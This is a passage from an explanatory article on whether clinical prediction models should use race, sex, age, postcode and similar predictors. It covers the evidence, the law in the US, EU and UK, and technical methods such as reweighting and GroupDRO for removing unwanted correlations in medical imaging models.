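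The study measures the benefit of restoring time and does not test which equation is more accurate. The policy also depended on hospitals having recorded race, because otherwise nobody could have identified the patients the old factor had delayed.

### Colorectal cancer and family history

Including race in a model can also correct for a flaw in another predictor. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black, to predict who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. A family history of the disease is a standard warning sign, but earlier studies had found that medical records capture it less reliably for Black patients.

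In this group, 5.9% of Black participants reported a family history, compared with 8.4% of white participants, although Black participants had slightly more cancer. A reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74 among white participants but made no visible difference among Black participants (odds ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.29).

Zink's team compared a race-unaware model with a race-aware one that could weight family history differently for each racial group. The race-unaware model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants. The race-aware model was better calibrated for both. Black participants made up 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk under the race-aware model, compared with 66.1% under the race-unaware model. Removing race could therefore reduce the number of Black patients offered screening.

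The AUC barely reflected this because it does not measure calibration. Among Black participants it rose from 0.608 to 0.611, so an analyst comparing only AUCs would have concluded that race made no difference.

Missing family histories cannot be the whole explanation. If 10% of Black participants had a family history but only 5.9% reported it, about 4% of those recorded as having none would actually have one. If the true effect were the same as in white participants, this would lower the odds ratio only from 1.74 to about 1.7. Other errors must contribute, such as relatives' cancers recorded as the wrong type, or else some unmeasured difference. The pattern persisted when the team added income, education and insurance to the model. Whatever the cause, including race lets the model stop relying on reported family history for Black patients, for whom it carries little information. Better family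 histories would be a more direct solution, but a clinic can't obtain them quickly.

Adding race is riskier when the label records a doctor's decision. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained two models on 376,211 emergency visits in Boston. The AUC was 0.839 with race and 0.838 without it. But adding race lowered the predicted chance of admission by an average of 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 for white patients. Doctors had admitted 43% of the white patients and 29% of the Black patients. That gap may partly reflect differences in illness and partly unequal treatment, and a model that uses race reproduces both. Cancer registries have much less of this problem, although people who never see a doctor may get a late diagnosis or none.

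### What a more accurate prediction is worth

Better calibration helps a patient only if it changes a decision. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) measured this benefit in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* with a simple model of *utility*, which puts health gains and costs on a single scale.

Treating someone who would otherwise get the disease counts as a gain of 1. Treating anyone at all has a cost, which covers side effects, money and time. Leaving a patient untreated counts as 0. On average, then, treating a patient gains the patient's risk minus the cost. Guidelines ideally set the treatment threshold at the risk where the two cancel out, so the cost must equal the threshold:

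expected gain from treatment = patient's risk − threshold

Coots's team used guidelines that set the risk threshold for statins, which lower cholesterol, at 7.5%. If a patient's true risk is 8.5% but a race-unaware model estimates it at 7%, the patient goes untreated and loses 0.085 − 0.075 = 0.01, a hundredth of the benefit of treating someone who would have fallen ill. Errors that change a decision mostly affect patients close to the threshold, for whom the benefits and drawbacks of treatment nearly balance.

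The team applied this to three race-aware models. The last two columns show net benefit in the same units, per 10,000 people.

| Decision | Threshold | Same decision with or without race | Benefit of the race-unaware model over treating or screening nobody | Extra benefit from using race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statins for heart disease | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
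| CT scans for lung cancer | 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

The gains were largest for Black people with the heart model, Asian people with the breast cancer model and Hispanic people with the lung cancer model. No group gained more than 17 per 10,000. But across 100 million adults, even an extra 2.0 per 10,000 is equivalent to 20,000 full benefits.

These figures assume that the race-aware models are right. The team produced the race-unaware predictions by averaging the race-aware ones over racial groups, weighted by each group's share of people with the same other risk factors. Under that assumption, using race cannot do worse overall than ignoring it. The results therefore show how much race would help in an accurate model, and they don't apply if the label is biased. The calculation also assumes that every patient benefits equally from treatment. If early treatment helps one group more than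 another, using race could help more.

*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found that including race mattered more for some groups than others. When a model based on age and body mass index estimated a 1% risk of diabetes for Asian Americans, about 2% actually had it. Adding income, insurance, access to food, family history and several body measurements did not remove the error, so analysts can't assume that social information will replace race. Using race changed the screening decision for 16% of Asian people but only 3% of Black people. If a screening test costs $100 in money and time, the gain from using race averaged about $1.50 per person, and nearly $8 per Asian person. The team concluded that such gains may not justify using race if it makes patients trust doctors less.

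### Why scarcity changes the answer

The argument that little is at stake near the threshold fails when there are too few treatment places for everyone who would benefit, because the cut-off then depends on the number of places.

Suppose statins were so scarce that only people with a predicted risk above 12% could have them. If a race-unaware model predicted a risk of 11% for a patient whose true risk was 13%, that patient would not get them. Treatment would still be worthwhile above 7.5%, so the patient would lose 0.13 − 0.075 = 0.055, more than five times the loss of the patient at 8.5%.

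This loss of 0.055 leaves out the gain to whoever gets the place instead. If that person's true risk is 11%, they gain 0.035, so the net loss to patients overall is 0.02. A health system that wants the greatest total benefit will consider the net loss, but the patient it turned away can reasonably complain about the full 0.055.

Coots's team calculated the effect of a 12% risk cut-off, which about a quarter of the people in their heart disease data exceeded. Using race would raise the net benefit for Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from 533 with the race-unaware model. Higher-risk Black patients would move up, and lower-risk white, Hispanic and Asian patients would move down. The team used the same cut-off for both models, so the number of people treated may differ between them. If the number of places were fixed, the cut-off would have to change, and the gain might be different. For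 breast cancer, using race added little even when places were scarce.

The ethical question also depends on whether the treatment is scarce. If there is enough of it, a more accurate score can help every group, because treating one patient takes nothing from another. But if the treatment is scarce, adding or removing a term for race moves places from members of one group to members of another. A hospital that rations care therefore can't avoid the issue by choosing a race-unaware model, and it needs to compare the losses with and without the term.

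### Lung function and heart disease

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out. Its software compares the result with the volume expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. Vyas and colleagues report that American spirometers lowered the expected volume by 10–15% for Black patients and 4–6% for Asian patients. If the expected volume is 4 litres, a 15% correction lowers it to 3.4 litres. A Black patient who blows out 3 litres then reaches 88% of the expected volume instead of 75%. By a common rule of thumb, anything under 80% suggests a problem, so the correction can make a patient with damaged lungs look healthy.

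The right reading is harder to determine for lungs than for kidneys, because researchers can measure the kidneys' filtering directly and check the estimate against it. The expected lung volume is only an average of other people's measurements. If Black participants' lungs were smaller on average because of pollution or poor nutrition in childhood, the correction hides real damage. If the difference partly reflects body proportions, removing the correction will label some healthy people as ill. A lower reading can bring earlier treatment or a disability payment, but it can also rule someone out of a lung operation or a job as a firefighter.

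The American Thoracic Society, the main professional body for lung specialists, has updated its recommendations to move away from race-based equations. CERCA, a coalition of New York City health systems, had campaigned for this change. In October 2024, twelve health systems around Philadelphia dropped race from four tools (AONL, *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*), including spirometry and the birth calculator (Delco Today, *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments*, 2024). KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions doing the same as of November 2026.

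In March 2026, new heart disease guidelines from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology also dropped race, replacing the race-aware equations that Coots's team had studied with a set called PREVENT. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments*, the physician LaShyra Nolen welcomes the change and suggests that removing race made the science more accurate.

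PREVENT may well be more accurate, but we can't tell from the comparison whether removing race is the reason. The old equations used data on people who had joined studies between 1968 and 1990. The new ones use more recent data on about 6 million patients and add predictors such as kidney health. To isolate the effect of race, someone would have to fit PREVENT twice to the same data, once with race and once without, and compare calibration in each group.

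### Sex, age, poverty, insurance and postcode

The 2021 kidney equation left out race but kept sex and age. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives the full formula. For patients with raised creatinine, it reduces to:

kidney function = 142 × (creatinine / κ)^(−1.2) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 if female

In this equation, κ is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women. At age 60, with a creatinine of 3.8 mg/dL, a man has an estimated GFR of 17.4 and a woman 13.0. The adjustment for sex makes her result about 25% lower than his, a larger difference than the 16% adjustment for race that caused so much harm.

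The usual justification is that women have less muscle on average and so produce less creatinine, which means that the same blood level indicates a woman's kidneys are filtering less than a man's. Supporters of the race factor made a similar claim about muscle in Black people, but Vyas and colleagues cite research that casts doubt on it. The evidence that muscle explains the difference in creatinine is much stronger for sex. But sex is only a stand-in for muscle, and the equation will misestimate kidney function in a frail man or a female weightlifter. Using cystatin C reduces that error too.

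Age predicts most diseases, and a model without it would often be useless. Using age also differs morally from using race because people pass through every age. A rule that favours 70-year-olds over 40-year-olds can therefore treat everyone alike over a lifetime, but a rule that favours one race can't. Using age fairly is harder when treatment is scarce, because ranking patients by risk usually favours the old, while ranking them by the years of life that treatment would add favours the young. More accurate predictions wouldn't show which ranking is fairer.

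Other factors may be objectionable even if they have little or no legal protection. The birth calculator that Vyas and colleagues criticised estimates the chance of a vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean. The study behind it found that insurance and marital status also correlated with success, but the developers left those out and kept race. Few doctors would want to tell a patient that her chances are lower because she is unmarried. Developers should question several other predictors for the same reason.

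- *Poverty.* Leaving it out can underestimate a poor patient's risk. In a comparison of hospitals, putting it in can excuse bad care. If poor patients die more often partly because their hospitals treat them badly, a rating that expects more deaths among the poor will make those hospitals look acceptable. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons, which publishes the heart surgery calculator, has acknowledged concerns that such factors may "adjust away" differences in the quality of care.
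- *Insurance status.* This mostly describes access to care, and it can change when someone loses a job. Uninsured patients may recover badly because nobody arranges their follow-up appointments. A hospital can use that correlation to arrange them. Refusing surgery on the same grounds would punish patients for a problem that the health system could fix.
- *Postcode.* PREVENT can use it as a sign of local deprivation. As a proxy for race, it can also bring back part of what the developers removed. It describes the neighbours as well as the patient, and a rich person in a poor district gets the wrong value. Household income or measured air pollution would be more specific.

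For all three, acceptability depends heavily on what a high score leads to. Using postcode is easier to defend in PREVENT, where patients with a higher predicted risk are offered treatment, than in a model that turns patients away because they are likely to have poor outcomes.

### Four questions, in order

*Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* (Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, 2024) provides a 31-item checklist for prediction models in which race may matter. It separates bias from fairness, which is useful because a score can be equally accurate for every group and still lead to an unfair decision. Four questions cover most of the choice about a single characteristic, and their order matters because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

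1. *Is a more direct measure available?* For kidney function, cystatin C removes most of the reason to use race. For donor kidneys, some researchers have proposed replacing the donor's race with a test for variants of the APOL1 gene. The analyst should check that the substitute works by comparing calibration in each group, since income and insurance did not replace race in the diabetes study. If it does work, the characteristic can go.
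2. *Do decisions change?* The analyst runs the model with and without the characteristic on the same patients and counts those who cross the threshold, separately for each group. Each changed decision then counts according to the patient's distance from the point where treatment becomes worthwhile. If almost nothing changes, the simpler and less divisive model is the better choice. If the label reflects past decisions by doctors, as in the admission study, any apparent gain from race is suspect.
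3. *Who gains and who loses?* An average can hide a large effect on a small group, as it did for Asian Americans in the diabetes study. The analyst should state whether a higher score brings help or a refusal and, if places are limited, who gives one up. A characteristic that mainly takes care away from a group that already gets too little should not stay, even if it improves the AUC.
4. *Would patients accept it?* Nolen describes her unease at having to ask or guess a patient's race in order to fill in the old heart calculator, but one doctor's account can't show what patients think. CERCA has set up community advisory boards to bring patients into these decisions. The people to ask first are those whose predictions would change, and they need to hear what leaving the characteristic out would cost them as well as what using it implies. When treatment is not scarce, they don't all have to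 agree. A doctor can explain both estimates and let each patient decide which one to use.

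## What discrimination and data law requires

Even if doctors and patients accept a predictor, the law may forbid using it, or may forbid collecting the data needed to check whether it is fair. These rules differ between countries.

An imaginary hospital uses a model to choose patients for a care programme. The model omits race but uses postcode. The hospital serves a northern and a southern district, each with 1,000 equally ill patients. Past spending was lower in the northern district, so the model selects 5% of patients there and 10% in the southern district.

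| | Black patients | Selected | Other patients | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 800 | 40 | 200 | 10 |
| South | 200 | 20 | 800 | 80 |
| Both districts | 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 1,000 | 90 (9%) |

### Intent, effect and proxies

*The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* (Rosenbaum, 2026) defines the two kinds of discrimination that American lawyers distinguish. *Disparate treatment* is intentional discrimination, such as refusing patients because they are Black. *Disparate impact* is the discriminatory effect of a rule that looks neutral. Such a rule is usually lawful if there is a good enough reason for it and the same aim cannot be achieved with less harm.

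Discriminatory intent is hard to prove. In 1979, the US Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for state jobs, although nearly all veterans were men. Legislators knew this, but the Court required proof that they passed the law because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it.

Discrimination through a proxy can be intentional or unintentional. In the postcode example, Black and white neighbours have the same chance of selection, so the model looks neutral. If a manager chose postcode to keep Black patients out, the discrimination would be intentional. But often a developer supplies many variables, and the algorithm gives weight to postcode partly because it correlates with race. Some of the effect is then the same as if the model had used race, even though nobody intended it.

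Courts can infer intent from how closely a proxy matches the protected group. In *Schmitt v. Kaiser*, members of a health plan argued that it discriminated against people with hearing disabilities by covering cochlear implants but no other treatment for hearing loss. According to a court filing by the pharmacy chain CVS (2020), the appeals court found no plausible claim of intentional discrimination, but let the members try again to show the "fit" between the excluded treatments and the disability. In the imaginary hospital, 80% of northern patients are Black and 20% of southern ones are. That fit is fairly close, but it would probably not prove intent without other evidence.

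### The American rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health care law, forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Most hospitals do. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued detailed regulations under it. One of them, 45 CFR 92.210, covers "patient care decision support tools", meaning anything from a paper flowchart to a neural network that supports clinical decisions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024) sets out its three parts:

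1. *A general prohibition.* Hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations must not discriminate through their use of these tools.
2. *A duty to identify.* They must make reasonable efforts to find the tools they use whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
3. *A duty to mitigate.* For each tool found, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from its use.

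The prohibition took effect in July 2024 and the two duties in May 2025.

Hospitals had objected that they buy most of their tools and cannot audit them all. HHS replied, in the explanation published with the rule in the Federal Register (2024), that hospitals need not obtain the developer's training data. But a hospital that has reason to suspect a problem should check public sources or ask the developer, and it remains responsible for its own use of the tool whether or not the developer is also liable. In judging whether an organisation's efforts are reasonable, HHS considers its size, whether it has altered the tool and whether it has a process for evaluating tools. HHS would expect more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice.

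The rule does not require any particular form of mitigation. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) suggests letting staff override the tool, auditing it in real use and testing whether its output changes with the patient's race, sex or age. Race attracts the most scrutiny. Showing a sound clinical reason for using age may be enough.

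The rule covers software that decides whether an insurer will approve a treatment, but not billing, scheduling or staffing tools that are unrelated to clinical decisions. Hospitals do not have to tell patients which tools they use.

The most important omission is that hospitals do not have to look for every tool that uses a proxy, or indirect measure, for race or the other traits. HHS decided that there were too many possible proxies to require this. The general prohibition still covers discrimination by proxy, so a hospital can break the law by using a tool that it had no duty to look for. HHS advises caution with tools known to use proxies.

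The duty to identify would not apply to the imaginary hospital's model if it used only postcode and past spending, but most clinical models also use age or sex, which is enough to trigger the duty. The duty to mitigate then refers to "the risk of discrimination" from the tool, without limiting this to the trait that triggered it, so read literally it would require the hospital to consider race as well. The Office for Civil Rights seemed to favour a broad reading in January 2025, when it listed pulse oximeters among the tools that may need mitigation even though they don't use a protected trait as an input. That guidance came from an earlier administration, though, and the National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* cautioned that much would depend on how officials interpreted the rule's undefined terms.

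### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi ruled in *Tennessee v. Kennedy* that HHS had exceeded its powers by extending the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity, and it voided parts of the 2024 regulations to the extent that they did so. The official notice in the Federal Register does not list section 92.210, the rule on decision tools, among the affected provisions. In June 2026, HHS said it would continue to enforce the regulations on race, colour, national origin, age, disability and the remaining aspects of sex. The rule on decision tools is therefore still in force in December 2026.

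HHS has also narrowed what it treats as discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. Its Title VI regulations had long prohibited practices with discriminatory effects (disparate impact) as well as intentional discrimination. On July 23, 2026, HHS announced that it was ending liability for disparate impact, with immediate effect. It will still consider statistical disparities, but only as evidence of intent.

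HHS argues that Title VI itself forbids only intentional discrimination, and that the old regulations encouraged hospitals to make decisions by race to avoid investigation. According to LeadingAge (2026), an association of non-profit aged-care providers, HHS also believes that disparate-impact liability raises constitutional problems, causes confusion and makes compliance more expensive. The Department of Justice (2025) had amended its own Title VI regulations in December, citing the wording of the statute and an executive order by President Trump.

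Critics focused mainly on the Justice Department's version. Rosenbaum, a professor of health law, points out that the statute bans "discrimination" without the word "intentional", and that officials interpreted it to include effects almost as soon as Congress passed it. She credits the disparate-impact test with influencing where health services open and whether patients get interpreters. In *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections*, the National Health Law Program objects that harmful effects will become harder to find and remedy, and that the public had no chance to comment. HHS did not invite comments on its rule either.

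Rosenbaum is right about the wording, but the Supreme Court supports HHS's reading of what the statute forbids. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Court read Title VI itself as banning only intentional discrimination. It assumed, without deciding, that agency regulations could go further. It also ruled that individuals could not sue to enforce those regulations, which left enforcement to the government. Now that HHS has withdrawn its broader regulation, patients harmed by a neutral rule have practically no remedy under Title VI.

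The July rule's effect on Section 1557 is unsettled. LeadingAge notes that HHS changed only its Title VI regulations, and Rosenbaum calls disparate impact a core feature of Section 1557. But Section 1557 defines its protection by reference to Title VI and other older laws, and borrows their enforcement methods. Its 2024 regulations refer hospitals to the Title VI regulations for specific prohibitions, and those no longer cover discriminatory effects. A court could conclude that, for race, Section 1557 now prohibits only intentional discrimination. Claims about sex, age and disability rest on other statutes, which the July rule did not affect.

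The postcode model's gap between 6% and 9% might therefore no longer be enough on its own for a federal case about race. HHS could still investigate whether the hospital chose postcode because of race. Closing the gap by adding points for Black patients could itself lead to a claim of intentional discrimination, because HHS deleted a provision that had allowed special consideration of race to reach underserved groups. Replacing past spending with a measure of illness, as Obermeyer's team did, carries less legal risk because it corrects the cause of the gap without treating anyone differently by race.

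### The European Union

The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers health care and forbids both direct and indirect discrimination, which roughly correspond to disparate treatment and disparate impact. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice applied it to a Bulgarian electricity company that had installed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The Court held that the directive also protected the woman who complained, who ran a shop in the district but was not Roma. The practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it because of ethnicity. Otherwise, it would be indirect discrimination unless it was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

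The same test would apply to the postcode model, including to the 200 northern patients who are not Black. To defend the model, the hospital would need to show that using postcode was necessary. A technical comparison with a version that leaves out postcode is legal evidence on this point. If that version finds ill patients just as well, postcode is not necessary.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs which data the hospital may use. Article 9 forbids processing data on health, genetics, racial or ethnic origin and other sensitive categories unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, medical care, and research that meets conditions set by law. Age, sex and postcode are not on the list, but a disability will usually count as health data. In 2022, the Court held that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait can also count as sensitive,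 in a case where the name of a person's partner could reveal their sexual orientation. Article 9 is therefore likely to apply when an analyst uses postcodes to estimate patients' ethnicity. It is less clear whether it also applies to a model that uses postcode but never estimates ethnicity.

The AI Act of 2024 added a specific permission. Developers of *high-risk* systems, a category that includes much medical software, have to examine their data for bias. The Act let them use sensitive data to detect and correct it, but only under strict conditions:

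- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- the developer limits reuse of the data, restricts access to it and does not pass it on to others
- the developer records why it needed the data and deletes them once it has corrected the bias.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, extends the permission to organisations that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk. The European Commission had proposed lowering the standard for using the data from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but the legislators kept the original standard. The permission covers only testing and correction, so it does not allow a developer to use ethnicity for any other purpose.

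The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, such as emergency triage and deciding who is eligible for public health services. They apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need outside approval, including many medical devices. If the imaginary hospital is public and its model decides who is eligible for care, the 2027 date is likely to apply. The Race Equality Directive and the GDPR already apply to the model.

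### The United Kingdom

The Equality Act 2010 also distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination does not require a bad motive. In a case that reached the House of Lords in 1990, a council let people of pension age swim free. The pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The judges held that this was direct discrimination because pension age depended on sex. Postcode matches race much less exactly, so the hospital's model would probably raise a question of indirect discrimination. The hospital would have to show that using postcode was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

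Public bodies, including National Health Service (NHS) hospitals, must also consider how their decisions affect equality. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that a Welsh police force had breached this duty by not checking whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court did not accept that this excused the force. An NHS hospital that bought the postcode model without checking its effect on different ethnic groups would be in a similar position.

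### Testing for discrimination without race data

An analyst needs to know patients' race to produce the table at the start of this section. The legal obstacles to getting that information differ between countries.

British law is the most accommodating. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to use data on ethnicity and health to monitor equality of treatment, as long as they do not use the data to make decisions about particular people. Individuals can opt out.

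American hospitals routinely record race, and federal privacy rules generally let them use those records to check the quality of their care. Hospitals mainly worry that a disparity they discover could become evidence against them. Under the 1979 ruling, knowing about a disparity does not prove intent to discriminate, but keeping the model after finding an equally good alternative would look bad. Rosenbaum fears that the Justice Department's hostility to racial classification could threaten the government's own data collection.

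In much of the EU, data on race and ethnic origin often do not exist. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity could not classify people by race or ethnic origin, and French hospitals do not routinely record either. The AI Act's permission to process sensitive data does not oblige anyone to collect them.

Analysts sometimes estimate race from surnames and addresses instead. This works especially badly for a model that uses postcode. Suppose an analyst at the imaginary hospital counts every northern patient as Black and every southern patient as not Black. The selection rates would then appear to be 5% and 10%, a gap of 5 percentage points instead of the true 3, because the analyst would be comparing districts rather than races.

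A better approach is to ask a random sample of patients for their ethnicity, with explicit consent. A hospital with tens of thousands of patients would need answers from about 1,200 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a rate of 6% in one group and 9% in another. A separate team can hold the answers, match them to the model's scores and give the developers only the totals for each group. The results may still be biased if patients who refuse differ from those who agree, and people who distrust the hospital may be the most likely to refuse.

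## Remove an unwanted correlation and check that it is gone

Methods for removing an unwanted correlation range from simple changes to the data or inputs to highly technical changes in how a neural network represents an image. Analysts should usually start with the simple methods, which need fewer resources, are easier to explain to clinicians and have often done about as well in published comparisons.

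In an invented set of 10,000 chest X-rays, 1,000 show a collapsed lung, and 800 of those also show a chest drain. Of the other 9,000, only 90 show a drain. Like the network that Oakden-Rayner's team studied, a network trained on these images could come to rely on the drain.

### Better data and better inputs

The most dependable remedy is to collect images in which the shortcut and the disease occur separately, in this case X-rays of collapsed lungs taken before treatment. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared networks of several designs, each trained on one public collection and tested on others. All of them performed well on the collection they were trained on and poorly on the others, mainly because of differences between the datasets. Switching to a newer network is therefore unlikely to make up for a bad dataset.

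Collecting new data takes time and expert labelling, and pooling records from more hospitals may not be enough. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* describes models that predict death in hospital from pooled records of hospitals in one American region. Pooling improved the models' AUC and calibration in other regions, but the share of deaths they missed still differed by a median of 4 percentage points between minority and majority patients.

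Dropping the variable takes even less work. It works when no other input carries the same information, so it suits the hour of a blood test better than race. The equivalent for an image is to crop out the corner with the metal token, but cropping out a chest drain would also remove part of the lung. If the gap between subgroups stays the same after retraining, the model has probably found a proxy for what was removed.

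Replacing a proxy such as race with a direct measurement such as cystatin C requires an extra test for each patient. The replacement has failed if calibration still differs between groups.

### Edit what a readable model has learned

In the readable pneumonia model from Caruana's team, each curve supplies one term of a sum:

log-odds of death = constant + term for age + term for asthma + …

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose the asthma term is −0.7, which roughly halves the odds. If a patient's other predictors give a 10% risk of death, having asthma lowers the predicted risk to about 5%. An analyst can set the term to zero, which restores the 10%, or follow the doctors' advice that asthma is dangerous and set it to +0.7, which raises the predicted risk to 18%.

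Editing the asthma term after training is usually better than deleting the asthma column and retraining. Without the column, retraining would shift some of asthma's apparent protective effect to related predictors, such as an inhaler prescription. If asthma stays in during training, its term captures most of that effect, and the analyst can then remove that term. To limit the effect of proxies for race, the analyst can similarly train the model with race included and then set the race term to the same value for every patient.

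The edit takes minutes, but the analyst has to judge what the new value should be. Hospital records can't confirm that +0.7 is right, because they describe only patients who received hospital care. The edited model will also score slightly worse on ordinary test data, because patients with asthma in those data did survive more often. Part of the asthma effect may remain in the terms for pairs of predictors, so the analyst should check those terms and then check calibration again.

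### Rebalance the data

Most image models have no term to edit. The analyst can instead give each training image a weight that makes the label and the unwanted feature unrelated:

weight = P(label) × P(feature) / P(label, feature)

The top of the fraction is the share of images that would have this combination if label and feature were unrelated, and the bottom is the share that actually has it. For collapsed lungs with a drain, the weight is 0.1 × 0.089 / 0.08, or 0.11.

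| Group | Images | Weight of each image | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 800 | 0.11 | 89 |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 200 | 4.56 | 911 |
| No collapse, drain | 90 | 8.9 | 801 |
| No collapse, no drain | 8,910 | 0.92 | 8,199 |

After weighting, drains appear in 8.9% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung and 8.9% of those without, so detecting a drain no longer helps to predict the label.

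The drawback is that a few images now carry much of the result. The 200 collapsed lungs without a drain supply 91% of the weight for the disease. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted images that would be about as informative:

effective number = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

For the 1,000 collapsed lungs, this comes to about 240. Labelling mistakes also matter more. Ten wrongly labelled X-rays in the group with a drain but no collapse would have a total weight of 89, the same as the combined weight of all 800 collapsed lungs with a drain. Such mistakes are likely in that group, because a patient with a drain and no recorded collapse may have an incomplete report.

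The calculation also shows which images to collect. Another 600 collapsed lungs without drains would raise the effective number from 240 to about 950.

Weighting can also distort calibration. In the weighted data, 10% of patients without a drain have a collapsed lung, but the true figure is 2.2% (200 out of 9,110). A network trained with these weights will therefore overestimate these patients' risk about fourfold on average, until the analyst recalibrates it on patients like those it will be used for.

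*SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested simple weighting on the detection of collapsed lungs in CheXpert, a public collection of X-rays from Stanford. The test used a simple classifier fitted to image features from a network already trained on medical images. The unwanted feature was any visible medical device. Weighting raised accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of disease and device from 35.6% to 71.0%.

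In a test on photographs of skin lesions, the unwanted feature was a ruler in the picture. The unweighted classifier was 98.2% accurate overall but 0% accurate in its worst group. Weighting raised accuracy in that group to 58.6% but lowered overall accuracy to 74.8%. A clinic would have to decide whether finding the cancers in that group is worth so many more errors elsewhere.

Weighting requires every image to be labelled for the unwanted feature. To reduce this work, Nadir's team had an expert label a few examples and used a program to label the rest by similarity. Errors in the automatic labels put images in the wrong group, so a person should check a sample, especially from the smallest groups.

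### Train for the worst-off group

*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or GroupDRO, changes what the training algorithm tries to minimise. Ordinary training minimises the average *loss*, a measure of how wrong the predictions are, over all patients. GroupDRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

choose the model with the smallest value of max over groups (average loss in the group)

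Suppose one network has a loss of 0.9 on images of collapsed lungs without a drain, which make up 2% of the images, and 0.1 on all the others, so its average loss is 0.116. Another network has a loss of 0.15 in every group. Ordinary training would select the first network because its average loss is lower. GroupDRO would select the second because its highest group loss is lower, even though it is slightly worse on the other 98% of images.

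The algorithm gives every group a weight. After each batch of images, it raises the weights of the groups with the highest losses, so that they have more influence on the next step. The analyst needs group labels and enough images in each group. If a group has too few, the network can memorise them, and the group's loss then falls in training while errors on new patients stay high. The method can also give most of the weight to a group whose loss is high only because its labels are wrong.

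Yang and colleagues tested GroupDRO on X-rays from Boston. Networks trained in the ordinary way to detect an enlarged heart had miss rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. GroupDRO closed the gap on new patients from the same hospital with little change in AUC.

### Retrain only the last layer

A network that relies on chest drains may still have learned to recognise a collapsed lung. Its last layer, which combines the internal features into an answer, may just give the drain too much weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced a remedy for this that needs little compute, called deep feature reweighting. The analyst freezes the rest of the network and retrains the last layer on a small set of images in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label. On standard test problems,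 such as recognising birds against misleading backgrounds, this matched or beat methods that need much more compute.

The method's results on medical data are less convincing. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that it can improve accuracy in the worst-performing group, but that the retrained network remains susceptible to the shortcut. This may be because the frozen features do not capture the disease well enough for any choice of final weights to help. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) describes a version that selects features from every layer, which usually does better than retraining the last layer alone.

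In Nadir's comparison, last-layer retraining reached 58.6% in the worst group of chest X-rays, compared with 71.0% for simple weighting. This difference doesn't show which method is better, because last-layer retraining used a network first trained on everyday photographs, while weighting used features from a medical network.

### Remove the trait from the internal features

More technical methods aim to stop the network from encoding the unwanted trait. Images differ in how much information about the trait they contain. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports AUCs between 0.642 and 0.986 for recognising a patient's group across eleven combinations of dataset and trait. A network could hardly use the trait as a shortcut when the AUC is at the low end of this range.

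*Adversarial training* adds a second classifier that tries to predict the trait from the network's internal features. The layers that produce those features then adjust to make this quantity as small as possible:

error on the diagnosis − λ × error on the trait

Because of the minus sign, training favours features that can't be used by the second classifier to predict the trait, and λ sets the weight of this goal relative to the diagnosis. Brown's team used the same mechanism in shortcut testing to reduce how strongly a model encoded age.

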